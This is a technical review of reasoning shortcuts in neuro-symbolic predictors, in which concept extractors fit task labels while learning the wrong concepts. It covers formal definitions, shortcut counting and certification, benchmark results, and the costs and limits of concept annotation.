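# Mitigating reasoning shortcuts with concept annotations, active correction and prototypes: costs, limits and failure cases

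## What a reasoning shortcut is

Some AI systems reach a decision in two steps. A neural network first picks out human-readable facts in an input, such as "pedestrian present" or "red light" in a dashcam image, and a reasoning step then applies fixed rules to those facts. Engineers build systems this way so that decisions comply with traffic law or safety requirements, and so that people can see which facts led to each decision. But marking every fact in every image is expensive, so developers usually train the network on the final decisions alone. A system trained this way can decide correctly while getting the facts wrong, a failure that researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

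*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a self-driving car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If the car's network predicts a red light whenever either one is in view, the car still stops every time it should, and an observer could not tell it from a car whose network distinguishes the two. But suppose the same network is used in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. When a pedestrian steps onto the road during an emergency, the network predicts a red light and the ambulance drives on. The error now matters because the ambulance's rules, unlike the car's, treat pedestrians and red lights differently.

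### The parts of a neuro-symbolic predictor

This literature calls the facts concepts, the final decision the label, and the rules that connect them the prior knowledge, written K. In a neuro-symbolic (NeSy) predictor, a neural concept extractor turns an input into probabilities over concepts, and an inference layer uses K to derive the label from those probabilities. People named the concepts when they wrote K, but the training data contain only inputs and labels, so nothing in the data ties a name to its meaning.

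Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey of the field, describe an image for which the extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2, independently of each other. Three combinations of these concepts imply "stop": a red light alone (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72), a pedestrian alone (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02) and both together (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18). The probability of "stop" is their sum, 0.92. In general, for an input x, a label y and concept combinations c,

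p(y | x; K) = Σ over c of 1{c and y satisfy K} · p(c | x),

where the term in braces equals 1 if the combination and the label together satisfy K and 0 if they do not. (When K permits several labels for one combination, the formula also needs a normalising constant.) Training adjusts the extractor to make the correct labels as probable as possible.

The sum allows reasoning shortcuts because its value does not depend on which of its terms supplies the probability. If an image shows a pedestrian and no traffic light, an extractor that assigns probability 1 to a pedestrian gives "stop" a probability of 1. An extractor that assigns probability 1 to a red light does the same, so both get the same training score.

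Three NeSy predictors appear in most of the experiments. DeepProbLog computes the sum above in a layer of probabilistic logic and assigns zero probability to any label that contradicts K. Semantic Loss uses the negative logarithm of the same sum as a training penalty on a neural network that predicts both concepts and labels, and it does not use K after training. Logic Tensor Networks translate K into fuzzy logic, in which statements have degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and train the extractor to make K as true as possible. The three can give different predictions when the extractor is unsure, but they all predict the same label when it is certain of one combination of concepts. A shortcut that maps each true combination to one fixed wrong combination therefore works equally well in all three, and switching between them does not remove it.

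*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) also tests concept bottleneck models. These models also predict concepts first and then use them to predict the label, but they replace K with a linear layer whose weights are learned from data. Without any concept labels in training, such a model is an ordinary neural network.

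### Why more data and better training do not help

The formal definition dates from the 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues. Write L(θ) for the average log-probability that a predictor with weights θ assigns to the correct training labels. A reasoning shortcut is a concept distribution p_θ(C | X) for which

L(θ) = max over θ′ of L(θ′), and p_θ(C | X) ≠ p_true(C | X).

A predictor has learned a reasoning shortcut when it fits the labels and K as well as any choice of weights could, but its concepts still differ from the true ones. An undertrained network with poor concepts does not count, because more training or more examples might fix it, whereas they are not enough to fix a reasoning shortcut.

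In their 2026 survey, Marconato and colleagues redefine a shortcut as a type of map from true concept combinations to predicted ones. A map is a shortcut if it gives the right label for every combination in the training data but gets at least one possible combination wrong. This definition also covers models that predict the correct concepts for every combination in the training data but the wrong concepts for combinations outside it. Researchers can also use it to count a task's shortcuts before training a model.

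Better optimisation does not remove a shortcut, because a shortcut is already an optimum. The survey describes a digit-addition task with two training examples: an image of 4 and 5 with the label 9, and an image of 3 and 2 with the label 5. A model that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right. More images of the same two pairs would not rule out this reading, but new pairs can. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 forces the model to read 5 as 5, and the sums then determine the other three digits.

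For some rules, however, even complete training data can't rule out shortcuts. The car's training set could include every combination of lights and pedestrians, and an extractor that confuses the two would still produce the right labels. Marconato and colleagues tested this with complete training data on two tasks, finding the parity of three bits and adding two handwritten digits. For each predictor, they trained models until they had 30 that fit the labels almost perfectly, then inspected the concepts. On the parity task, every model had taken a shortcut, even though the extractor received the true bits as input. On addition, the rates were 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for Semantic Loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks. A model that processes both digits together can, for example, output "1, 3" for an image of 3 and 1 and still get the sum right. When the researchers made the models process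 each bit or digit separately, the rate fell to zero on both tasks. Separate processing is not enough when the training data are incomplete, as the MNIST-EvenOdd example below shows.

Label accuracy cannot distinguish a correct model from a shortcut model. Both give the same labels on the training examples and on new examples of the same combinations. Accuracy on held-out data from the same source therefore gives a developer no basis for preferring the model with the right concepts.

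Not every model at risk takes a shortcut, since training may happen to find the true concepts. Marconato and colleagues concede that it is hard to gauge how often shortcuts occur in real applications, but they point to many benchmark studies in which ordinary training produced them.

### Three test tasks

Bortolotti and colleagues built a benchmark suite, rsbench, from tasks with known shortcuts. Three of these tasks appear often in work on defences against shortcuts.

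In MNIST-EvenOdd, the task is to add two handwritten digits. The concepts are the digits, the label is the sum, and K is the rule of addition. Of the 100 possible ordered pairs, only 16 occur in training: eight pairs of even digits, such as 0 + 6 and 4 + 8, and eight pairs of odd digits, such as 1 + 5 and 3 + 9. A model can read the odd digits correctly, misread 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7, and still get every training sum right, since 0 + 6 becomes 1 + 5, 2 + 8 becomes 3 + 7, 4 + 6 becomes 5 + 5 and 4 + 8 becomes 5 + 7. Reading the digits separately does not prevent this, because the model misreads each even digit the same way every time. Its sum is always off by one on pairs that mix an even digit with an odd one, but the training data contains no such pairs.

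Each input in Kand-Logic, which is named after Wassily Kandinsky's paintings, is a set of small images, three in the standard dataset. Each image contains three objects, and the concepts are their shapes (square, triangle or circle) and colours (red, yellow or blue). The label is whether the images fit a common pattern, by default that they all have the same number of objects in one colour or the same number in one shape. Because the rule is the same for shape and colour, the extractor can report colours under the names of shapes without changing the predicted label. The concepts are also harder to separate than digits, since an object's shape and colour occupy the same pixels.

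BDD-OIA is the realistic dataset, made up of frames from real dashcams, 16,082 of them for training. The task is to predict which of four actions (moving forward, stopping, turning left, turning right) are permissible. K derives the actions from 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as a green light, a stop sign or an obstacle on the road, and also contains rules such as "stop excludes moving forward". The dataset has annotations for all 21 concepts, which researchers can leave out of training and use afterwards to see what the model learned.

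### Scoring the concepts

These studies repeatedly use two scores, both of which require concept annotations on the test data. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a model's predictions of a concept that are correct) and recall (the share of the concept's true occurrences that the model detects). F1(C) averages F1 over the concepts, such as the ten digits in MNIST-EvenOdd or the 21 road concepts in BDD-OIA, and equals 1 for a perfect extractor.

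Concept collapse, Cls(C), measures how far a model merges different concepts into one. Bortolotti and colleagues define it as

Cls(C) = 1 − p/m,

where m is the number of concept values that occur among the true or the predicted concepts, and p is the number that the model predicts at least once. In BDD-OIA a "value" is a whole combination of the 21 concepts. The model above that reads even digits as odd ones uses five of the ten digits, so its collapse is 0.5. On a test set in which all ten digits are equally common, its F1(C) would be 0.35.

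Low collapse is weak evidence that a model has learned the right concepts. If a model swaps two concepts, always reading 0 as 1 and 1 as 0, it still uses every value and its collapse is zero. When Bortolotti and colleagues trained DeepProbLog to compute the parity of four handwritten bits, it scored 0.99 on the labels and its collapse was 0.01, but its concept accuracy was 0.51, about the same as guessing. High collapse indicates a problem, but ruling one out requires a score such as F1(C) or a full confusion matrix.

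The table gives results for predictors without any defence, as measured by Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*.

| Task | Predictor | F1(C), higher is better | Cls(C), lower is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Semantic Loss | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Kand-Logic | DeepProbLog | 0.25 | 0.66 |
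| Kand-Logic | Semantic Loss | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Kand-Logic | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 0.08 | 0.82 |

The same kind of model can score very well on labels. In the 2023 experiments of Marconato and colleagues, Semantic Loss reached a label F1 of 0.993 on MNIST-EvenOdd with a concept F1 of 0.002. The gap was narrower on BDD-OIA, where DeepProbLog scored 0.714 on labels and 0.394 on concepts. For certain actions, it predicted the same combination of concepts whatever the true combination was. Its concept score is almost five times the figure in the table for the same predictor and dataset. These scores depend heavily on the set-up, so comparisons are safest within a single study.

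### What shortcuts harm and what they leave intact

A predictor with a shortcut can be as accurate as a sound one on familiar data. It also complies with the rules just as well, at least in designs such as DeepProbLog that use K to infer the label. Semantic Loss doesn't guarantee compliance at test time, with or without a shortcut. Marconato and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are not an issue when the only goal is accurate and compliant labels. But compliance here means only that the label agrees with the concepts the model predicted. The ambulance that drives towards a pedestrian is compliant in this sense, because its extractor detected only a red light.

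Shortcuts do harm when someone relies on the concepts themselves, most plainly when a model is reused on a new task. This can't be tested in a controlled way on BDD-OIA, which has no means of generating new scenes, so Bortolotti and colleagues built a simulated counterpart and tested the trained models under the ambulance's rules. Label F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.62 for DeepProbLog and from 0.82 to 0.72 for Logic Tensor Networks. Shortcuts probably don't explain the whole drop, because these models also made mistakes under the original rules, and a plain neural network, which has no rule layer to replace, fell furthest, from 0.93 to 0.47.

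Further training can extend the confusion to new objects. Marconato and colleagues warn that if developers later teach the car to stop at stop signs, the extractor may classify those as "red light" too, since it already uses that concept for more than one thing that makes the car stop.

Reasoning shortcuts also make explanations unreliable. When the system stopped for a pedestrian, its explanation would be a red light that was not there. The decision was right, so a user has little reason to doubt the explanation, and an engineer who trusts it will look for faults in the wrong place.

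Reasoning shortcuts can also undermine formal verification. Engineers may want to prove that a vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road. If the system takes only pixels as input, they need a definition of "pedestrian" to state that property, and some verification methods take it from a trained concept extractor. If the extractor classifies pedestrians as red lights, the proof can be valid without showing that the vehicle stops for pedestrians.

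## Counting the shortcuts a task allows

Before training a model on a task, researchers can count the shortcuts the task allows. The count shows how far labels alone determine the concepts. It also helps explain the defences against shortcuts, which change different parts of the calculation.

### The formula and its four factors

Suppose a model responds to each combination of true concepts, g, with one fixed combination of predicted concepts, α(g). The map α records, for example, whether the model reads a pedestrian as a pedestrian or as a red light. Write β(g) for the label that K gives to a combination. The model gets the label right whenever β(α(g)) = β(g), even if α(g) is not g. Marconato and colleagues derived the count in 2023 by adding up the maps that pass this test on all the training data. Subtracting one for the correct map leaves the deterministic shortcuts:

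number of shortcuts = Σ over α in A of 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in S} − 1.

S is the set of concept combinations that occur in the training data, and A is the set of maps the extractor can learn. The formula assumes that each input determines its true concepts and that K gives each combination exactly one label.

Four factors determine the number of shortcuts. The rules determine β, and more maps pass when more combinations share a label. The covered combinations make up S, and each one is another test that a wrong map can fail. The extractor's architecture determines A. For example, a network that reads each digit separately cannot learn a map in which one digit's reading depends on its neighbour. The training objective sets the conditions for passing. If developers train on labels alone, a map passes if it reproduces the labels. Adding other terms, such as a penalty for wrong concepts,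 can rule out some of these maps. Every defence in the later sections acts on at least one of these factors.

### Two worked examples

The earlier addition task has two training pairs, 4 and 5 (label 9) and 3 and 2 (label 5). One network classifies every digit separately, so it assigns each digit a single value from 0 to 9. The values for 4 and 5 must add up to 9, which allows ten combinations, from 0 and 9 to 9 and 0. The values for 3 and 2 must add up to 5, which allows six, from 0 and 5 to 5 and 0. The two pairs have no digit in common, so any of the ten can go with any of the six, which gives 60 possible maps from digits to values. One is correct and the other 59 are shortcuts.

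These 60 maps cover only the four digits that occur in training. The data don't restrict how the model reads the other six digits, and including them would multiply the number of maps by a million.

The two extra sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, cut the number of maps from 60 to 6 and then to 1, but only because the network processes each digit separately. A network that processes both digits together can assign a different value to a 5 in each pair. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, six add up to 5, nine add up to 10 and nine add up to 8, so 10 × 6 × 9 × 9 = 4,860 maps would still fit all four examples.

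Suppose the car must stop for a red light (C1) or a pedestrian (C2), the training set includes all four combinations of these concepts, and the extractor sees the whole image. When neither concept is present, the label is "go". Only that combination gives "go", so the model has to predict it correctly. In each of the other three cases, the label is "stop", and the model can predict any of the three combinations that imply it. This gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps from true to predicted concepts. One is correct, so the other 26 are shortcuts. One shortcut swaps the two concepts, and another predicts a red light alone in all three "stop" cases.

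Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, give a general rule for counting the maps that fit the labels when the data are complete and the extractor reads the whole input. If n combinations share a label, that label contributes a factor of nⁿ, and the number of maps is the product of these factors over all labels. For the parity of three bits, each of the two labels has four combinations, so there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 maps. If K gives every combination its own label, as 2 × C1 + C2 does for two bits, each factor is 1 and only the correct map fits.

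Separate processing removes all 26 shortcuts from the stopping task. The prediction for "red light" now depends only on whether there is a red light, and the same goes for "pedestrian". When neither is present, both predictions must be "no". The model must therefore detect the red light in an image with only a red light, because nothing else can produce the label "stop". Likewise, it must detect the pedestrian in an image with only a pedestrian. The result depends on having both kinds of image. If every pedestrian in the training set appears with a red light, one shortcut returns, in which the model never detects pedestrians but still gets every label right.

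The count is most informative when it is zero, because training can avoid shortcuts even when the count is large. For the addition of two digits with complete data and joint reading, the general rule gives about 5 × 10⁷⁸ maps. A map picked at random would almost certainly be wrong, yet about 17% of the Semantic Loss models that Marconato and colleagues trained on this task avoided a shortcut.

### Shortcuts that spread their probability

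The formula counts only deterministic shortcuts, but a model can also divide its probability between several combinations. When shown a pedestrian and no red light, it might give probability 0.5 each to a pedestrian alone and a pedestrian with a red light. Both combinations imply "stop", so the label still gets probability 1.

Marconato and colleagues proved that, for predictors based on probabilistic logic such as DeepProbLog and Semantic Loss, any weighted mixture of optimal maps is also optimal. A task with one deterministic shortcut therefore has infinitely many other shortcuts, at least in principle. A predictor that treats concepts as independent can't represent some of these mixtures. For instance, it can't divide its probability between "pedestrian alone" and "red light alone" without also giving some to "both" and "neither".

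They also proved the converse, that under the formula's two assumptions every optimum is a mixture of deterministic optima. So if the correct map is the only deterministic optimum, it is the only optimum, and removing the deterministic shortcuts removes all shortcuts.

Marconato and colleagues' 2026 survey gives a condition, called extremality, under which this also holds for other predictors. If a predictor divides its probability between two combinations with different labels, such as the digits 0 and 1 (sum 1) and the digits 0 and 2 (sum 2), it must be less confident of its best label than if it were certain of whichever combination gives the more confident prediction. Dividing probability across labels then always lowers the likelihood. Probabilistic logic meets the condition, and so do Logic Tensor Networks with standard fuzzy operators.

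The guarantee fails when K permits more than one label for the same combination. There may then be optima that are not mixtures of deterministic ones, and these may be the only optima. Removing the deterministic shortcuts would not remove these other optima. The guarantee also applies only to models that reach the optimum.

### When labels are enough

The count does not measure how wrong the concepts can be. A theorem by Yang and colleagues (2024), which Marconato and colleagues restate in their survey, compares a model's label risk with its concept risk in the worst case. These risks are the average negative log-probabilities that the model gives to the true labels and the true concepts.

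The theorem depends on how many concept combinations K rules out for each label, averaged over the labels in the data. This average reaches its maximum, the total number of combinations minus one, when every label leaves just one combination. If the average is lower, some extractor has a label risk of zero and an unbounded concept risk. In the stopping task, "stop" rules out one of the four combinations and "go" rules out three. If half the images are labelled "stop", the average is 2, below the maximum of 3, so the theorem applies.

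The risk is unbounded because it takes the logarithm of the probability given to the true combination, and that probability is zero when the model is certain of a wrong one. The theorem also assumes that the extractor can learn any map, and it shows that a very bad extractor exists, but not that training will find it.

Labels can be enough when the extractor is more restricted. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, studied a single classifier that reads each of M inputs separately. Each input is an independent draw from the same source, and a known rule turns the M true values into a label. They proved that labels are enough to learn the values, whatever the source, if and only if the rule satisfies a simple condition:

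label(a, a, …, a) ≠ label(b, b, …, b) whenever a ≠ b.

Wang and colleagues call this condition M-unambiguity, and the 2026 survey calls it k-unambiguity. Digit sums meet it, because two 4s and two 3s have different sums. The XOR of two bits, which is 1 when the bits differ, does not, because 0, 0 and 1, 1 both give 0. A model that swaps 0 and 1 therefore gets every label right while misreading every bit. The parity of three bits meets the condition, since three 0s give 0 and three 1s give 1. This agrees with the experiment in which separate processing removed every shortcut from the three-bit task.

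The condition is necessary because the source might contain only one image. Every training example would then be that image repeated M times, and if a wrong reading gave the same label, no amount of data would correct it. The condition is sufficient because independent draws will sometimes put the same misread value in all M positions, and the predicted label will then differ from the true one.

Such examples can be rare. If a model misreads 1% of inputs in the same way, both inputs in a pair have the error only once in 10,000 pairs. The general bound on concept error is therefore weak. It shrinks with the M-th root of the label error, and the number of examples needed for a concept error of ε grows roughly as 1/εᴹ. The bound is much stronger for sums, where misreading any one digit changes the total, so concept error falls in proportion to label error. Products don't have this advantage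 because misreading a digit can leave the result unchanged, as with 0 × 1 and 0 × 2.

Independent draws are a strong requirement. In the running example, 4 always appears next to 5 and never next to another 4, so the theorem does not apply and the 59 shortcuts remain. MNIST-EvenOdd also violates the requirement because it never pairs an even digit with an odd one, which independent draws would sometimes do.

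### Counting with software

An extractor that reads the whole input allows about 17 million maps with three yes-or-no concepts and more than 10¹⁹ with four, so listing them one by one soon becomes impossible. The rsbench suite by Bortolotti and colleagues therefore includes a program, countrss, that counts maps without listing them.

The program countrss represents a map as a table of zeros and ones that shows which predicted concept value corresponds to which true one. It then writes the requirement that the map gives the right label for every training combination as a logical formula. Each solution of the formula is one map, so a model counter, a solver that counts such solutions, can count the maps. For harder tasks, countrss uses an approximate counter whose result lies within a chosen margin of the true number with a chosen probability.

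Bortolotti and colleagues counted the possible maps from true to predicted bits for two rules on three bits. With complete data, they found 6 maps for AND (the label is 1 if all three bits are 1) and 24 for XOR (the label is 1 if an odd number of bits are 1). Both totals include the correct map. The 6 AND maps correspond to the six possible orders of the three bits. Under XOR, a model can also invert any two bits without changing the label, so each order allows four maps: one with no bits inverted and one for each of the three pairs.

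With only one training example, the number for XOR rose to 192. For AND, it rose to 48 if the example had the label 1 and to 336 if it had the label 0. An example with the label 1 is more useful because only one combination of bits makes AND true.

The program relies on the same two assumptions as the formula and can handle every rsbench task except BDD-OIA. It also assumes separate processing, because otherwise the logical formula would have far more variables than current solvers can manage. A low count therefore doesn't guarantee that a network that reads the whole image will have few shortcuts. The stopping task, for example, has 0 shortcuts with separate processing and 26 without it. Developers also need to know which concept combinations their training data contain, which is easy for generated data but usually requires annotating at least a sample of real images.

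### Certifying that no shortcut exists

A single shortcut makes a task unsafe, so a developer can check whether a task is safe without counting them all. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, developed a procedure that checks whether any shortcut exists. The developer supplies the intended map and the constraints that the training data and rules impose, such as "the readings of 2 and 3 add up to 5". The procedure checks that the intended map satisfies the constraints, then uses a logic solver to search for any other map that does. If the solver finds none, the procedure certifies that the task has no shortcuts. Otherwise it returns the shortcuts, which developers can use to repair the rules.

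By default, the search covers only one-to-one maps, in which no two true values share a reading. Takemura and colleagues ran it on eight tasks with and without this restriction, and stopped each search at 10,000 maps. The table shows five of the tasks. MNIST-Half is an addition task with the digits 0 to 4 and four training sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4.

| Task | Shortcuts among all maps | Shortcuts among one-to-one maps |
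|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 35 | 1 |
| Kand-Logic (reduced version) | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

The 35 shortcuts for MNIST-EvenOdd can be checked by hand. Once a model has a reading for 0, the training sums fix its readings of 6, 4, 8 and 2 in turn. These readings all stay between 0 and 9 only if the model reads 0 as a number from 0 to 5, so there are six ways to read the even digits. There are also six ways to read the odd digits, which gives 36 maps, one correct and 35 shortcuts.

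Searching only one-to-one maps can miss shortcuts, as MNIST-Half shows. The restricted search certifies MNIST-Half as free of shortcuts, but a model can still read 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2, and get every training sum right. Takemura and colleagues' own result for this task contradicts their argument that the restriction loses nothing when the question is only whether a shortcut exists. Merging concepts is also a common failure in practice, as the high collapse scores of undefended models show. Developers should therefore search all maps unless something in the model prevents it from merging concepts.

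The certificate is also limited to systems with explicit constraints. It assumes that a model reads each value the same way wherever it appears, so it does not cover a network that reads the whole image. The results for the larger tasks, Kand-Logic and BDD-OIA, are less informative because the researchers used between two and eight made-up examples instead of the real training set. Extra examples can remove shortcuts but not add them, so a certificate based on a few examples would remain valid for a larger set that includes them. But the 10,000 shortcuts found for BDD-OIA don't show how many its 16,082 training images would allow.

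Takemura and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete and that counting its shortcuts is #P-complete. A single alternative map is quick to check and proves that a task is unsafe, but there may be no equally short proof that a task is safe. No algorithm can decide every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Counting the shortcuts is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, because any such formula can be converted into a task with exactly one shortcut for each solution. These are worst-case results, and the capped search took less than 0.6 seconds on all eight test tasks.

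A quick test for one-to-one shortcuts is to swap two concepts at a time and check whether the labels stay correct. Any swap that keeps them correct is a shortcut, but a task with no such swap can still have shortcuts that rearrange three or more concepts. Takemura and colleagues give an example with three values, 0, 1 and 2, where the rules require each reading to be one more than the previous one, counting 0 as the successor of 2. Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but replacing 0 with 1, 1 with 2 and 2 with 0 satisfies every rule and gets every value wrong.

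## Dense concept annotation and its cost

The most direct defence against shortcuts is to train the network on labelled concepts. People label the concepts in some or all of the training inputs, and developers add a term to the training objective that penalises the network for predicting anything else. Enough annotations remove every shortcut, but the number needed depends heavily on the task. Two labelled digits can be enough for one task, while another would need more images than anyone could collect.

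### The added loss and its guarantee

Training on labels maximises the log-probability of the correct label. For an input x with annotated concepts, concept supervision adds the term

Σ over i in I of log p(C_i = g_i | x),

where I is the set of annotated concepts and g_i is the true value of concept i. If an image shows only a pedestrian but the extractor is nearly certain of a red light alone, the label term is still close to its maximum. The new term is strongly negative, because the extractor gives the true values almost no probability.

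In the count, a map from true to predicted concepts now has to pass a second test. It must still give the right label for every combination in the training data, and it must also satisfy

α_i(g) = g_i for every annotated concept i and every annotated combination g.

The second test therefore requires annotated concepts to map to themselves. Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that the maps that pass it are the deterministic optima of the concept term. If people annotate every concept on every possible combination, only the correct map passes. This result doesn't depend on K, so it holds even when K permits several labels for one combination, where the guarantee based on labels fails. It covers only the concepts, so a model that learns its own rules can still get the rules wrong.

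With fewer annotations, the result holds only for the annotated concepts on the annotated combinations. The rules and the extractor's architecture determine whether the model's other concept predictions are also fixed.

### How far one label reaches

In the running digit-addition task, the training pairs are 4 and 5 (label 9) and 3 and 2 (label 5). A network that reads each digit separately has 59 shortcuts. If an annotator labels a 4, the network must read 4 as 4, and the sum of 9 then forces it to read 5 as 5. The other pair still has six possible readings, so five shortcuts remain. Labelling a 3 as well fixes 3 and, through the sum, 2, which leaves no shortcuts.

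If the annotator labels a 4 and a 5 instead, the second label adds no information because the first label and the sum already determine the reading of 5, so five shortcuts remain. Some methods try to avoid redundant labels by requesting labels where the model is uncertain.

The count treats all images of a 4 as identical. A real network would need many labelled 4s to recognise the digit in different handwriting, but it still wouldn't need any labelled 5s.

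Labels constrain the extractor much less when it reads the whole image. In the task where a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, such an extractor has 26 shortcuts. Annotating both concepts in images of a pedestrian alone fixes how the extractor reads that combination only. The other two "stop" combinations still have three possible readings each, which leaves nine possible maps from true concepts to predicted ones, including the correct map.

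| Annotations in the stopping task | Maps that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 26 |
| Both concepts, one "stop" combination | 9 | 8 |
| Both concepts, two "stop" combinations | 3 | 2 |
| Both concepts, all three "stop" combinations | 1 | 0 |
| Red light only, every combination | 4 | 3 |

The last row shows the effect of annotating one concept everywhere. If an image has no red light but the label is "stop", the model must predict a pedestrian. If there is a red light, the label is "stop" with or without a pedestrian, so the model can predict either. It has these two options for both red-light combinations, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 maps.

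Annotating only pedestrians also leaves three shortcuts, but they are less dangerous than most of the original 26. With any of the three, the model detects every pedestrian and can be wrong only about whether there is also a red light. An ambulance that may cross red lights but must stop for pedestrians would therefore behave correctly. Marconato and colleagues recommend targeting annotations in this way in their 2026 survey, because some confusions, such as those about the type of obstacle on the road, may not matter for later tasks, while confusing a pedestrian with a red light does.

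### The exponential worst case

Marconato and colleagues extended their rule for complete data and whole-input extractors to cover annotation. If people annotate v of the n combinations that share a label, that label's factor in the number of possible maps falls from nⁿ to nⁿ⁻ᵛ. For the parity of three bits, there are initially 65,536 maps, and annotating each combination divides the number remaining by four. After seven of the eight combinations are annotated, four maps remain and three of them are shortcuts, so removing every shortcut requires annotating all eight.

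The number of concept combinations that people must annotate grows in proportion to the number that exist, which doubles with each additional yes-or-no concept. In the worst case, the number they must annotate therefore grows exponentially with the number of concepts. The survey suggests restricting the extractor, for example by processing inputs separately, so that annotations carry over from one combination to another.

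For BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues (2023) counted the concept combinations that K allows: 288 for the nine concepts about moving forward and stopping, 64 for the six about turning left, and 64 for the six about turning right. Together these make 288 × 64 × 64, or about 1.18 million, combinations. The 16,082 training frames could show at most 1.4% of these, even if every frame showed a different one. If the network processed the three groups of concepts independently, annotations would have to cover only 288 + 64 + 64 = 416 combinations within the groups.

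A network that processes objects separately is difficult to build for street scenes. According to the survey, separate processing on BDD-OIA requires either bounding boxes, which datasets seldom include, or automatic segmentation, which can introduce errors.

The exponential figure assumes that the extractor can learn any map. Real networks are more limited, and one that has learned to detect pedestrians in thousands of annotated frames will often detect them in combinations it has never seen. The theory doesn't guarantee this, so developers have to test it on annotated data.

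### Experiments with concept supervision

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested concept supervision on MNIST-EvenOdd with very few concept labels and on BDD-OIA with the full set.

On MNIST-EvenOdd, they labelled only the digits 4 and 9, as Andolfi and Giunchiglia later did in their 2025 comparison. In theory these two labels are enough, because once the model reads 4 correctly, the training sums determine the other even digits, and the same is true of 9 and the odd digits. All the models processed the digits separately, and each result is an average over ten runs. Some runs also included a reconstruction term, which rewards concepts from which a second network can rebuild the image, or an entropy term, which rewards using all the digits about equally often. The table gives F1(C).

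| Predictor | No defence | Labels for 4 and 9 | Labels and reconstruction | Labels and entropy | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.880 | 0.962 |
| Semantic Loss | 0.002 | 0.215 | 0.615 | 0.415 | 0.472 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.986 | 0.985 |

The labels alone did not help DeepProbLog or Logic Tensor Networks. The theory describes models that have reached the optimum of both training terms, so this result doesn't contradict it. The DeepProbLog model that the researchers inspected misread even the labelled 4s and 9s, so it had not reached that optimum. For Logic Tensor Networks, the concept term interfered with the main objective, and the researchers reduced its weight to 0.01. The model they inspected used only three of the ten digits.

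Semantic Loss failed differently, learning to read 4 and 9 but still misreading other digits. Marconato and colleagues suspect the cause is the extra neural layer it uses to predict labels. Such a layer can produce the right sum from the wrong digits, so correcting 4 doesn't force the model to correct the digits that appear with it.

The choice of training settings may also have contributed. The researchers selected them first by label score and then by how well the model satisfied the added terms. This is common practice, but it favours models that fit the labels over models that fit the annotations. With the entropy term, two of the three predictors came close to the result that theory predicts, so the two labelled digits contained enough information, but ordinary training didn't use it.

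On BDD-OIA, the researchers trained DeepProbLog with annotations for all 21 concepts in every frame, again with ten runs for each set-up.

| Set-up on BDD-OIA | Label F1 | F1(C) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.714 | 0.394 |
| Labels and concepts | 0.682 | 0.605 |
| Labels, concepts and entropy | 0.683 | 0.617 |
| Extractor trained on concepts only, then frozen | 0.648 | 0.603 |

Annotation raised the concept score by half, to 0.605, and lowered the label score slightly. The concept score was still far from 1, even with every concept annotated. Competition between the two training terms can't be the main reason, because an extractor trained on concepts alone did no better. More likely causes are the quality of the annotations and the limits of the extractor, which received fixed features from a pretrained vision network.

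The annotations for left turns were especially poor. K permits a left turn only if at least one of three concepts is present: a left-turn lane, a green light for turning left, or a vehicle ahead turning left. In many frames labeled as permitting a left turn, the annotators had marked these concepts as absent. Marconato and colleagues reprint counts that show only 1,404 positive marks for the three concepts combined, compared with 7,805 for an ordinary green light. Every version of the model learned to predict that the three concepts were absent, and concept supervision did not prevent collapse for this action.

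The 2026 survey by Marconato and colleagues lists whether each defence prevents all shortcuts on several families of tasks. It lists concept supervision as doing so for digit arithmetic and for two sets of coloured-shape tasks, Kandinsky and CLEVR, but not for BDD-OIA, where annotation may still have prevented some shortcuts. The 2023 results are enough to explain the BDD-OIA entry, since the concepts for left turns still collapsed after full annotation.

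Developers could have found the left-turn problem before training by applying K to the annotations and comparing the results with the labels. If K derives "no left turn" from the annotated concepts but the label permits one, then an annotation, the label or K is wrong. This check takes almost no extra work, but it can find only errors that change the label.

### Keeping concepts from one task to the next

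A network can also lose correct concepts when it learns something new. In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) studied models that learn a series of tasks with shared concepts. Standard neuro-symbolic predictors forgot earlier tasks as they learned later ones. Standard remedies for forgetting helped, but the models could still have reasoning shortcuts.

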